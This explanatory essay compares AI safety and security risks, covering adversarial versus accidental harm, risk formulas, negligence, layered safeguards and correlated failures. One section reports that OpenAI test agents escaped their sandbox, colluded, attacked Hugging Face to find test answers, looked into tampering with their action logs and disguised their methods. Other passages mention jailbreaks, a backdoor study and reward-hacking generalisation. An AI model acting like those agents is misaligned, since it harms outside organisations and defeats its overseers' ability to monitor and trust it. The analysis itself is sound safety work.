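Suppose that, because of an error in training, the screener passes any payment whose reference contains an odd string of characters. The string turns up by chance in one payment in a million, and one payment in a thousand is fraudulent. If the banks handle a million payments a day, the flaw lets a fraudulent payment through about once in 1,000 days. Then a thief learns the string and writes it on every payment he steals. The screener has not changed, but it now passes all of his stolen payments.

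Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, make this point about AI systems in general. They write that a large enough record usually gives reasonable probabilities for accidents, apart from rare surprises. A record is much less useful for predicting attacks, because attackers keep changing their methods and can trigger a rare failure whenever they like. A bank could watch the screener handle a billion ordinary payments and still learn very little about what the thief can do.

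The two kinds of harm also call for different calculations. Let L(d, x) be the loss when a system with design d receives an input x. To reduce accidents, a developer looks for the design with the lowest average loss over the inputs that ordinary users send:

minimise over d: average of L(d, x)

Against attackers, the developer wants the design whose worst input does the least damage:

minimise over d: maximum of L(d, x)

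A safeguard can reduce average harm without doing much to limit the maximum. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests reduces accidental harm, but users can get round it with "jailbreaks", prompts written to defeat the refusals. Qi and colleagues think it a mistake to call the training worthless for that reason. They cite work on image recognition in which a defence that attackers had beaten still helped models cope with ordinary image corruption. It is also a mistake to overlook attackers because average results are good. Qi and colleagues searched Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 model and found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, with none of the five referring to attacks on AI.

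Harm from poor design and harm from malice also need different remedies. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and the recipient can repeat the calculation to see whether noise has changed anything. A checksum doesn't protect against someone who alters the message on purpose, because they can calculate a new one to match. To detect deliberate changes, the sender and recipient need a code that depends on a secret key.

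*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists separate measures for intentional and unintentional harm from AI. Developers can counter intentional harm by checking who their customers are, detecting and disrupting malicious users, and protecting the model from theft and tampering. The paper suggests better accountability and investigations into why systems fail as measures against unintentional harm.

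These measures can conflict. Publishing how a model works helps outsiders find its faults, but it also helps attackers, as Lin and colleagues point out. Aviation has had a worse conflict, which began when airlines reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out after the attacks of September 2001. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight used the locked door to keep the captain out and flew the plane into a mountain with 150 people on board.

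The law may also assign responsibility differently for the two kinds of harm. Qi and colleagues suggest, with caveats, that a US court could hold a company liable if it released a model without any safeguards and the model caused harm. If the company had followed best practice and a user deliberately defeated the safeguards, the court might decide that the user's act broke the link between the company and the harm. No settled standard defines what a developer should do to resist such attacks, which makes it even harder to blame the developer. A company therefore has some reason to describe a failure as an attack.

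### Five routes to harm

A hypothetical system has five routes by which something could go wrong. A hazard that arises on any of them has a 10% chance of doing harm. The developer cuts that chance to 1% on one route.

If hazards arise on the five routes at random and equally often, the average chance of harm falls to

(1% + 10% + 10% + 10% + 10%) ÷ 5 = 8.2%

An adversary who can choose the route will take one of the other four, so the risk from that adversary is still 10%.

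| Defence | Hazards at random | Adversary who can choose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One route cut to 1% | 8.2% | 10% |
| Four routes cut to 1% | 2.8% | 10% |
| All five routes cut to 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% |

The third row is the most worrying because a developer who had closed four of the five routes could truthfully report that accidents had fallen by 72%, while a well-informed attacker would hardly be hindered. The last row has the same total reduction as the second but spreads it evenly over all five routes, so it helps equally against accidents and attackers.

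This applies only to routes that are alternatives. In the cyberattack model described earlier, the steps came one after another, so a defence at any one of them cut the expected loss, as long as attackers had no way around it. A modeller therefore has to know whether a defence blocks a step every attack must take or just one of several paths. For a new AI system, there may be no full list of the paths.

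### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

After 2001 the US Department of Homeland Security and others ranked possible terrorist targets with a simple formula:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability the probability that it succeeds, and consequence the damage if it does. For the five routes, the formula underestimates the risk after the improvement if the analyst treats the threats as fixed. Before the improvement, an analyst with no information about the attacker's preferences gives each route a threat of one in five. After it, the analyst changes the vulnerability of one route to 1%, leaves the threats alone, and gets 8.2%. But an attacker who learns of the improvement will no longer use that route. Its threat falls to zero and the threat to each of the others rises to one in four, so the total is 4 × 0.25 × 10%,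 or 10% again.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argues that assigning a probability directly to an intelligent opponent's acts can produce mistaken estimates, because the opponent adapts. He also objects that the formula ignores correlations between the three factors. Suppose a bank's fraud reviewers are away one day in ten, a theft can succeed only on those days, and a thief makes one attempt a year to steal $1 million. Multiplying one attempt by an average vulnerability of 10% and a loss of $1 million gives an expected annual loss of $100,000. If the thief waits until the reviewers are away, the expected loss is $1 million.

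His alternative is to work out the attacker's most damaging response to each possible defence, then choose the defence that keeps that damage lowest. For the five routes, that means spreading the effort across them.

Brown and Cox (2011) show in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that a risk assessment can undermine itself if attackers read it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. One attacker reads the ranking and picks the middle attack, because the defender will be ready for the top two and the bottom two will probably fail. The attacks ranked most likely now have no chance of happening. Another attacker, who has no idea what will work, chooses the top-ranked attack, which would make even a random ranking come true.

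Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one of them, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting each toll to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed, so will choose whichever attack looks more likely to work.

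If the attacker can't learn anything more, he chooses B. The defender should then concentrate on B, because protecting heavily against it leaves 60,000 expected deaths (0.6 × 100,000), while light protection for both leaves 120,000.

Now suppose that the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that he learns it will and carries it out. Otherwise he switches to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The expected deaths are then

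heavy protection against B: 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000

light protection for both: 0.6 × 200,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 200,000 = 144,000

A different defence is now better, even though the defender has learned nothing new. Relying on his figures of 30% and 60% may lead him to the wrong choice even if they are accurate.

Brown and Cox were replying to Barry Ezell and colleagues, who had defended the usual method. Ezell's group argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether it concerns terrorism, earthquakes or engineering. They are right that a defender can always state a probability of attack. But the attacker will act on what he knows by then, so the defender needs to estimate what the attacker might find out. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, which compared the approaches on screening shipping containers for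 radioactive material, found this a complex judgement. It recommends methods that break the judgement into smaller judgements about what attackers want and how they would react.

This criticism applies more to multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence than to using them as the components of risk. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) judged the three a suitable way to break risk into parts, but that leaves open how to combine them.

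### What attackers don't know and can't afford

Few real attackers are as well informed as the one in the five-route example. An attacker who doesn't know which route the developer has improved may as well choose at random, which gives him an 8.2% chance of success, the same as for an accident. Attackers may also lack the skill to use every route. If half of them can use only the improved route, that half now succeeds 1% of the time and the rest still succeed 10% of the time, so the average falls from 10% to 5.5%. Even for an attacker who tries all five routes in turn, the chance of succeeding at least once falls from 41% (1 − 0.9^5) to 35%.

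Criminologists have tested whether blocking one route to a crime makes criminals switch to another. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras. Some crime moved to another place, time or method in 26% of the comparisons, whereas the figure would be close to 100% if criminals always switched to the next-best route. In 27%, nearby targets that had no new protection became safer.

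Most of those criminals were burglars and car thieves, who act on impulse or stick to what they know. An intelligence agency has more patience and more options. People who attack AI systems also learn from each other quickly, since one person can publish a jailbreak for thousands of others to copy. And an AI agent that can try many routes with little effort comes closer to the adversary who chooses the best one. Partial defences still help, but probably less against capable attackers than against amateurs, and for less time than a new lock does. For a system under serious attack, the 8.2% is better read as the lower end of a range that goes up to 10%.

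### Accidents, misuse and structure

Some harms involve neither a malfunction nor a malicious person. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, criticised debates on AI safety for dividing everything into accidents and misuse, and so looking only at the last step before the harm. They added a third, structural perspective on how technology and incentives shape what people do. Their historical example is the railways of 1914, which ran as intended and which nobody misused. By one much-debated account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped turn a crisis into a world war.

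AI might have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. If it helped one country track another's missile submarines, the second country might fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to strike early in a crisis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat this as a possibility that needs study.

They also suggest identifying structural causes by asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. A more careful engineer might have prevented an accident, and a criminal without access to the model could not have misused it. If the cause is structural, someone else would have done much the same thing. They compare this to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope matters more than which skier set it off.

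Chin lists the six types of large-scale harm that Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell set out in *TASRA* (2023), sorted by who is accountable. In "diffusion of responsibility", so many people contributed that no one is clearly answerable. "Bigger than expected" covers harm from AI that its makers didn't expect to affect society much, and "worse than expected" covers AI that they meant to have a large effect but that turned out to be harmful. With "willful indifference", the makers know about a harmful side effect and carry on. The last two types are weaponisation by criminals and by states.

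The division into safety and security comes from older fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and definitions of the two terms vary. Qi and colleagues define safety as protecting the outside world from the system, and security as protecting the system from outsiders. Lin and colleagues distinguish the two by intent, so that safety deals with unintended harm and security with deliberate attacks. The table applies three such sets of definitions to the same four cases.

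| Case | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Critch and Russell | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update freezes wages at forty banks | Accident | Worse than expected | Safety |
| The vendor knew of the fault but had a deadline to meet | Accident with a structural cause | Willful indifference | Safety |
| Pricing software raises margins at rival petrol stations | Structure | Diffusion of responsibility | Safety |
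| A gang has a chatbot write scam messages | Misuse | Criminal weaponisation | Unclear, unless the gang attacks the system |

Critch and Russell's scheme is the most useful for assigning blame because it separates the first two cases most clearly. The definitions based on security don't cover the scam messages, because a gang that asks a chatbot to write a polite letter from a bank hasn't attacked the chatbot, and the chatbot hasn't malfunctioned. A regulator with one office for AI faults and another for attacks on AI could find that neither office was responsible for dealing with the letter.

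Such gaps have had practical effects. US rules already required medical device makers to manage safety risks, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance to make sure they considered hackers, and Congress passed a law on the subject in 2022. Qi and colleagues note that Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both safety and security, so negotiators from different countries who agree to cooperate on "AI safety" may not have agreed to the same thing.

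Nobody has measured how much of the danger comes from poor design and how much from malice. The closest available evidence is a count of the risks people have written about. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and frameworks and were able to classify the causes of 1,480 of them. In the repository's first edition (2024), 37% of the risks were unintentional, 35% were intentional, and the rest were unclear.

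These shares are proportions of documented risks, so they don't measure how likely each kind of harm is. A danger that many writers mention can add many entries without being any more likely. Only 7% of the frameworks mentioned risks from AI agents interacting with one another, yet hundreds of agents attacked a company together just over three months after the paper came out. The repository also defines "intentional" broadly, as any expected result of pursuing a goal, whether a person's or an AI system's. If a firm expects its software to put people out of work, that harm counts as intentional even though the firm bears them no malice.

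### Negligence

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the project.

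Nobody at Uber wanted to kill a pedestrian, so the crash was a design failure. It resulted from a choice the engineers made, whose danger they could have foreseen, rather than from a fault they had overlooked.

Criminal law makes finer distinctions. The Model Penal Code, which many US states have drawn on, recognises four guilty states of mind. The vendor of the payment screener acts purposely if it wants the wages frozen, and knowingly if it is aware that this is practically certain to happen. It acts recklessly if it is aware of a substantial risk and ships the update anyway, and negligently if it should have been aware of the risk but wasn't. Only acting purposely is plainly malice. Design failure covers the other three, as well as faults that no reasonable person could have foreseen.

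AI researcher David Krueger thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI lies between accident and misuse and is structural, like climate change. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he objects that "accident" makes a disaster sound unforeseeable and so excuses people who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who set out to destroy the world. He expects the culprits to be fairly ordinary people who accept some risk to everyone else in return for a large benefit to themselves.

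Several researchers replied that calling something an "accident" doesn't excuse anyone. John Wentworth said he associates the word with obvious risks that nobody dealt with, which is how industrial accidents usually happen. Rohin Shah mentioned the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which people call accidents even though they blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the more forgiving word, because it suggests no particular person or company was at fault. Steven Byrnes pointed out that President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the US nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, assigned plenty of blame.

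Byrnes also defended the distinction itself, because newcomers often assume that warnings about AI killing people are about someone using it to kill, and they need a way to separate that from AI doing what its makers never wanted. Others suggested replacing "accident" with a word such as "recklessness". Rob Bensinger doubted this would work, since researchers who don't feel reckless would conclude that the warning was about somebody else.

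Krueger later clarified that he objects less to the two words than to the claim that they cover everything, and Byrnes agreed that they don't. If two countries fought a war with AI systems and wiped out humanity in the crossfire, each system might have done what its operators asked, and neither side would have to have been malicious.

Much of this dispute is about connotations. A term such as "design failure" partly avoids them, because it means that nobody intended the harm but leaves the question of blame open. Krueger's more important claim is that if developers cause harm by taking risks they understand, because they keep the gains and other people bear most of the losses, then neither better engineering tools nor catching criminals will stop them. Somebody has to change the developers' incentives. He offers no data on how much of the risk comes from such behavior, but the Uber case fits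 his description well.

### An attacker who exploits a flaw

Malice and poor design often cause harm together. The thief with the odd string of characters intended to steal, and the vendor built a screener that let him. Removing either cause would have prevented the whole loss, so it makes no sense to divide it into a share for malice and a share for design.

The combination of poor design and malice affects which remedy is better. Fixing the flaw stops everyone who might have learned the string, whereas an arrest stops only the thief. The fix is also usually cheaper, if the vendor can find the flaw. Lin and colleagues warn that a patch can open new weaknesses, so the vendor may have to patch the system several times as the thief finds new ways in.

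People also disagree about how seriously to take a weakness before anyone has used it to do harm. When researchers jailbreak a chatbot and get bomb-making instructions from it, critics often answer that the instructions are crude and available elsewhere. Qi and colleagues reply that the chatbot was supposed to refuse and didn't, and that the same weakness will matter more in a more capable model. Both can be right, because the critics are judging the harm today while the researchers are judging a defence that developers will keep relying on.

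### AI agents that attacked other organisations

A distinction based on human intent is hardest to apply when an AI system does something harmful that nobody asked it to do. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model for internal research. It ran them as agents in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, with some safeguards off to measure their full ability. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

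Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took from 9 to 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The company's investigators believe the agents were looking for the answers to the test. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with such tests.

METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, spent six days investigating at OpenAI without payment. According to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, which summarises their findings and OpenAI's, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway, and a few refused. About one in five looked into how to tamper with the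 records of their actions.

OpenAI's technical report called the agents' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. OpenAI had at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. By September, its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributed the intrusion to models that resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". ITWeb reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also covers "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its explanation of the incident.

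The scoring may have made matters worse. Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors examined it, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian account of an October article in Fortune. An agent that couldn't solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or someone caught it cheating. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and a cheat goes undetected with probability q. An agent that can't solve the task scores 0 if it is honest and q on average if it cheats, so cheating never lowers its score. If the testers took off c points for a cheat they caught, cheating would pay only when

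q > (1 − q) × c

With a penalty of 1 point, the agent would need a better than even chance of escaping notice. Knox thinks the missing penalty was probably one of several causes. The agents also worked hard to disguise how they had got their answers, apparently to pass a check on their methods that OpenAI's scoring didn't include. OpenAI says this didn't improve their scores.

An Anthropic experiment, which Financiarul also describes, supports the view that training can teach this behaviour. Researchers repeatedly rewarded a model for taking shortcuts on tasks with known loopholes. Afterwards it was more likely to break rules in new simulations, and in one exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers.

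According to Financiarul, Fortune counts the attack on Hugging Face among more than 100 incidents in which agents from leading AI laboratories reportedly left their test environments and attacked outside organisations, including the websites of US government agencies.

The attack on Hugging Face was a design failure if judged by human intent, since nobody at OpenAI wanted it. But unlike a faulty update, the agents searched for weak points, changed their approach when something failed, and covered their tracks. Chin separates hazards in which a system fails at something people want from hazards in which it succeeds at something they don't want, and this attack was the second kind. The adversary's column in the five-route table is the right one for estimating the risk from such agents, even though no human adversary was involved, because closing four of the five routes gives little protection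 if the agent can find the fifth.

Some differences between AI agents and human attackers are encouraging. The agents were after test answers and took little else, so the worst case is that an agent takes the easiest route to its goal, which needn't be the most damaging one. Developers can also change how they train and score an agent, an influence they don't have over criminals. But the threat of prison, which deters some criminals, has no obvious equivalent for an AI agent.

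On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, relaying NBC News, reports the state's claim that OpenAI knowingly tested risky models in an insecure environment, created foreseeable threats, and ignored warning signs. The state is in effect accusing OpenAI of recklessness. OpenAI's own technical report lends some support to that accusation, since it describes agents communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in internal software in early July, before the break-in.

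According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests but had made only 27 of those incidents public. Most of these incidents may not have been successful attacks. The complaint also cites an escape from a test environment on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before staff stepped in. No court has yet tested these allegations.

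California is suing OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition, and it can win on either claim without proving that OpenAI wanted to harm anyone. It seeks penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant and an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe up to $200,000, so the order would matter far more to OpenAI than the fine.

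## Why does adding safeguards not remove the risk?

Safeguards reduce the risk from an AI system but don't remove it, because each one misses some dangerous cases and different safeguards tend to miss the same ones. Extra safeguards can also cause new failures, and a system can do harm while every part of it works as intended. Still, layers of safeguards helped make commercial aviation many times safer, though under conditions that AI mostly lacks.

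### The case for several layers

Defence in depth means layering several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. Bengio and colleagues compare it to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together hold back an infection that none of them would stop alone. A company that runs a chatbot might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users send and what the model replies, and monitor accounts for abuse. Safeguards outside the company can add further layers. For example, if someone did get instructions for making a pathogen, a supplier of synthetic DNA could still refuse to sell them the DNA they needed.

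Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, doubt that any single technique can be reliable enough where a failure could be catastrophic. They compare one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If harm requires all ten to fail and they fail independently, harm occurs in one case in 10 billion. If all ten always fail together, harm occurs in one case in ten, compared with one in 100 with the single safeguard.

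Real safeguards fall between these extremes. Suppose three layers each miss 5% of dangerous requests. If their misses are independent, 0.05³ of the requests get past all three, or 1 in 8,000. Now suppose a tenth of each layer's misses are common to all the layers. Then 0.5% of dangerous requests get past everything, each layer misses a further 4.5% independently, and the share that gets through three layers is about

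0.005 + 0.045³ ≈ 0.0051

or roughly 1 in 200.

| Layers | Gets through if misses are independent | Gets through if a tenth of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 142 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 196 |
| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 200 |

A fourth layer barely reduces the risk, and even a hundred more with the same shared weakness could not bring the residual risk below 0.5%. Reducing the shared misses from a tenth of each layer's misses to a hundredth would help far more, because three layers would then let through only about 1 in 1,600.

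Another option is to add a layer that works differently. Even a layer that missed 30% of dangerous requests would cut the share that gets through to about 1 in 650, as long as it also missed only 30% of those that get past all the other layers. Dung and Mai therefore suggest that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique with unusual weaknesses to a better one that fails on the same requests as the others.

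### Programs that failed together

Engineers took the idea of redundancy from hardware. Two pumps rarely wear out on the same day, so the spare usually works when the main one fails. In N-version programming, separate teams each write their own version of the same program, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority result. But software fails because of design mistakes, not wear, and *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that these mistakes need not be independent.

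Knight and Leveson tested this method in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a 28th program they had good reason to trust.

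The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times in the million tests. But at least two programs failed on the same input in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently, and in two of those tests eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved students from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain it.

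Voting would still have been worthwhile. Based on the published counts, a single program would have failed 700 times in a million tests, while a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would have been at risk about 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. But if the failures had been independent, the vote would have been at risk only about once.

The programmers were students, most with less than a year's outside experience, and their programs were short. Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for other software. Advocates of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it.

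Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 that programs can fail together even when their programmers have no contact and share no habits, simply because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 5% of dangerous requests are hard to recognise, and each of three filters misses half of those but only about 2.6% of the rest. Each filter still misses 5% overall, but about 1 dangerous request in 160 gets past all three, and nearly all of those are hard ones. If every request were equally hard, only 1 in 8,000 would get through with the same 5% miss rates, so someone who looked only at each filter's average miss rate could not tell the two cases apart.

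*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are again experimenting with writing many programs to one specification, because language models have made programs so easy to write. If the same model writes all of them, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### AI systems that check one another

Many of the layers around an AI system are themselves AI systems, such as filters, graders and monitors. To add protection, they need to fail on different cases from the model they check, but Kim and colleagues' work on shared errors suggests that they often don't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, after correcting for their higher accuracy. It warns that as models improve, people find their mistakes harder to spot and rely more on other models to check them,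 even as those models become more likely to share the mistakes.

A checker of a different design may still make many of the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with specialised "decision models" at grading work against a list of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised model, even at higher effort settings, and using each vendor's higher-tier model didn't remove the overlap. Combining the two kinds of judge brought only small gains, both with this specialised model and with a second from another vendor. Two specialised models are too few to generalise from, and some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human graders who supplied the right answers.

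Safeguards applied in training can also share a weakness. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) on a model with a "backdoor" that made it behave badly only when a particular trigger appeared in its prompt. Three standard kinds of safety training, used together, did not reliably remove the backdoor.

Dung and Mai look at seven techniques for making AI systems safe and seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in a model's abilities beyond what a technique can handle. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though some differ enough to be worth combining. Their analysis is theoretical, and nobody has measured how often the techniques fail together.

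### Safe parts in an unsafe system

Sometimes a system fails even though every part works as specified. Suppose the payment screener from the earlier example is designed to hold any large burst of similar transfers until someone has checked it, and an employer's payroll software is designed to resend any payment that the bank hasn't confirmed within a minute. One payday, a burst of salaries triggers a hold. The payroll software sends them all again, the screener holds the even larger burst, and nobody gets paid.

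NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999. Investigators concluded that the jolt of the legs unfolding most likely caused the touchdown sensors to send a brief signal. The software registered this as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Such signals were normal for the sensors, and the software followed its written requirements.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers routinely confuse the safety of a component with the safety of a system. A good score on a test of bias or harmful behaviour is necessary, but it describes only the model, which is one component, and can't establish that the whole system of models, software, staff and incentives is safe. The paper compares this to the 737 MAX, where Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem's good performance on a military tanker was sufficient evidence.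 The subsystem differed in important ways on the MAX, pilots were not told about the differences, and two aircraft crashed.

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) note in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that good behaviour by each AI agent in a group does not guarantee a good result for the system, so someone has to assess the system as a whole. That system also includes people. In an example from *The Missing Variable* (2025), a small sensor glitch alters an AI system's output, and this combines with the operator's existing slight doubts about the system to make the operator ignore a critical warning.

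### Are some accidents unavoidable?

After the accident at Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory that accidents of this kind are inevitable in certain systems. A valve at the plant had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. A control room light went out, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument indicated too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply.

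In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some accidents will happen however well people run a system if it is both tightly coupled and interactively complex. Tight coupling leaves no time to intervene. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or understand at the time. A system can survive either property alone. For example, a university is complex but usually has time to fix problems, and engineers know most of the ways in which a tightly coupled dam can fail. When a system has both properties, he argued, an extra safety device is another part that can interact with the others. Perrow thought society should simplify such systems, loosen their coupling or, in the case of nuclear power, give them up.

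Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, drew a more hopeful conclusion from studying organisations, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. Staff in these "high-reliability organisations" trained constantly, looked for small signs of trouble, and let whoever knew most about a problem take charge of it, whatever their rank. In one often-told story, a seaman on a carrier reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where an engine might have sucked it in. The officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land while the crew searched for the tool, and they commended the seaman the next day. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends a similar attitude for AI researchers, with public audits of their work and a refusal to assume unknowns away.

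Nancy Leveson, who ran the software experiment with Knight, argues that accidents happen when nothing adequately controls how the parts of a system interact, and that engineers can design those controls. She rejects both Perrow's fatalism and a reliance on vigilant staff. Her method starts from the losses to avoid and the states of the system that could lead to them. Analysts then ask how each command could be dangerous, for example because it comes too late, lasts too long, or comes when it shouldn't. For the screener, they might conclude that it must never hold more than 2% of a bank's salary payments without a person's confirmation. That limit would contain both the faulty update and the conflict with the payroll software, even if nobody had foreseen either.

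These theories make different predictions about AI accidents. If Perrow is right, serious accidents should become more common as firms connect more agents and let them act faster, and careful firms should have them about as often as careless firms with similar systems. If the Berkeley researchers are right, accident rates should vary widely among firms that use the same models, and firms whose staff report mistakes freely should have fewer. If Leveson is right, most accidents should involve a hazard that a good analysis could have listed in advance.

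Testing these predictions would require records of accidents and near misses, along with a count of comparable deployments in which nothing went wrong. Few such records exist for AI. After an accident, an investigator can almost always name a control that would have prevented it, so Leveson's theory can be tested fairly only if analysts write down the hazards beforehand. Perrow's theory is also hard to test because he set no date by which an accident must occur, so even a long safe record would not refute it.

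Most of the evidence comes from studies of famous disasters. Kroll and colleagues observe that people usually knew of the danger beforehand and didn't act on it, which counts against the idea that such accidents are unforeseeable. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied the *Challenger* space shuttle, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, and concluded that an organisation can complete every safety process and still cause a catastrophe, and that AI developers face the same pressures. But a sample of disasters leaves out organisations that ignored similar warnings and were lucky, and those that acted in time. The attack on Hugging Face fits more than one theory. The agents interacted in ways that nobody had planned, as Perrow would expect, and OpenAI had also had warning signs.

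### Safeguards that add dangers

On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a US air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm sound the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and flashed his lights to stop them.

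In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warns that hiring more guards to protect US nuclear plants could increase the danger. An extra guard may be a thief's accomplice, with a key and knowledge of the other defences. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an accomplice, a force of ten has about a 1% chance of including one, and a force of 100 has about a 10% chance. Guards may also become less watchful because they assume that a colleague will notice any intruder. And managers who feel better protected may take more risks elsewhere.

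In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. The shared weakness could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse. But a simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn added some mechanisms of his own and cited interviews suggesting that they were already operating in some US plants. He insisted that this showed only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and did not prove extra guards useless.

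Each of Sagan's mechanisms has a plausible counterpart in AI. A monitoring program needs access to whatever it monitors, so an attacker who takes control of the program gains that access, and a faulty update can do the kind of damage that CrowdStrike's did. A company that builds on someone else's model may test it less because the developer has already tested it, while the developer counts on the company to add filters. A bank may let an agent make larger payments because a second agent is watching.

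Each added safeguard can also add false alarms. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 is dangerous, and each of three filters wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. Out of a million messages, the filters will flag nearly all of the 100 dangerous ones, along with almost 30,000 harmless ones. A person who reviews the flagged messages will see about 300 false alarms for every real one, and may start dismissing flags without reading the messages closely. The company could make the filters less sensitive, but then they would miss more dangerous messages.

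### How well do AI safeguards work?

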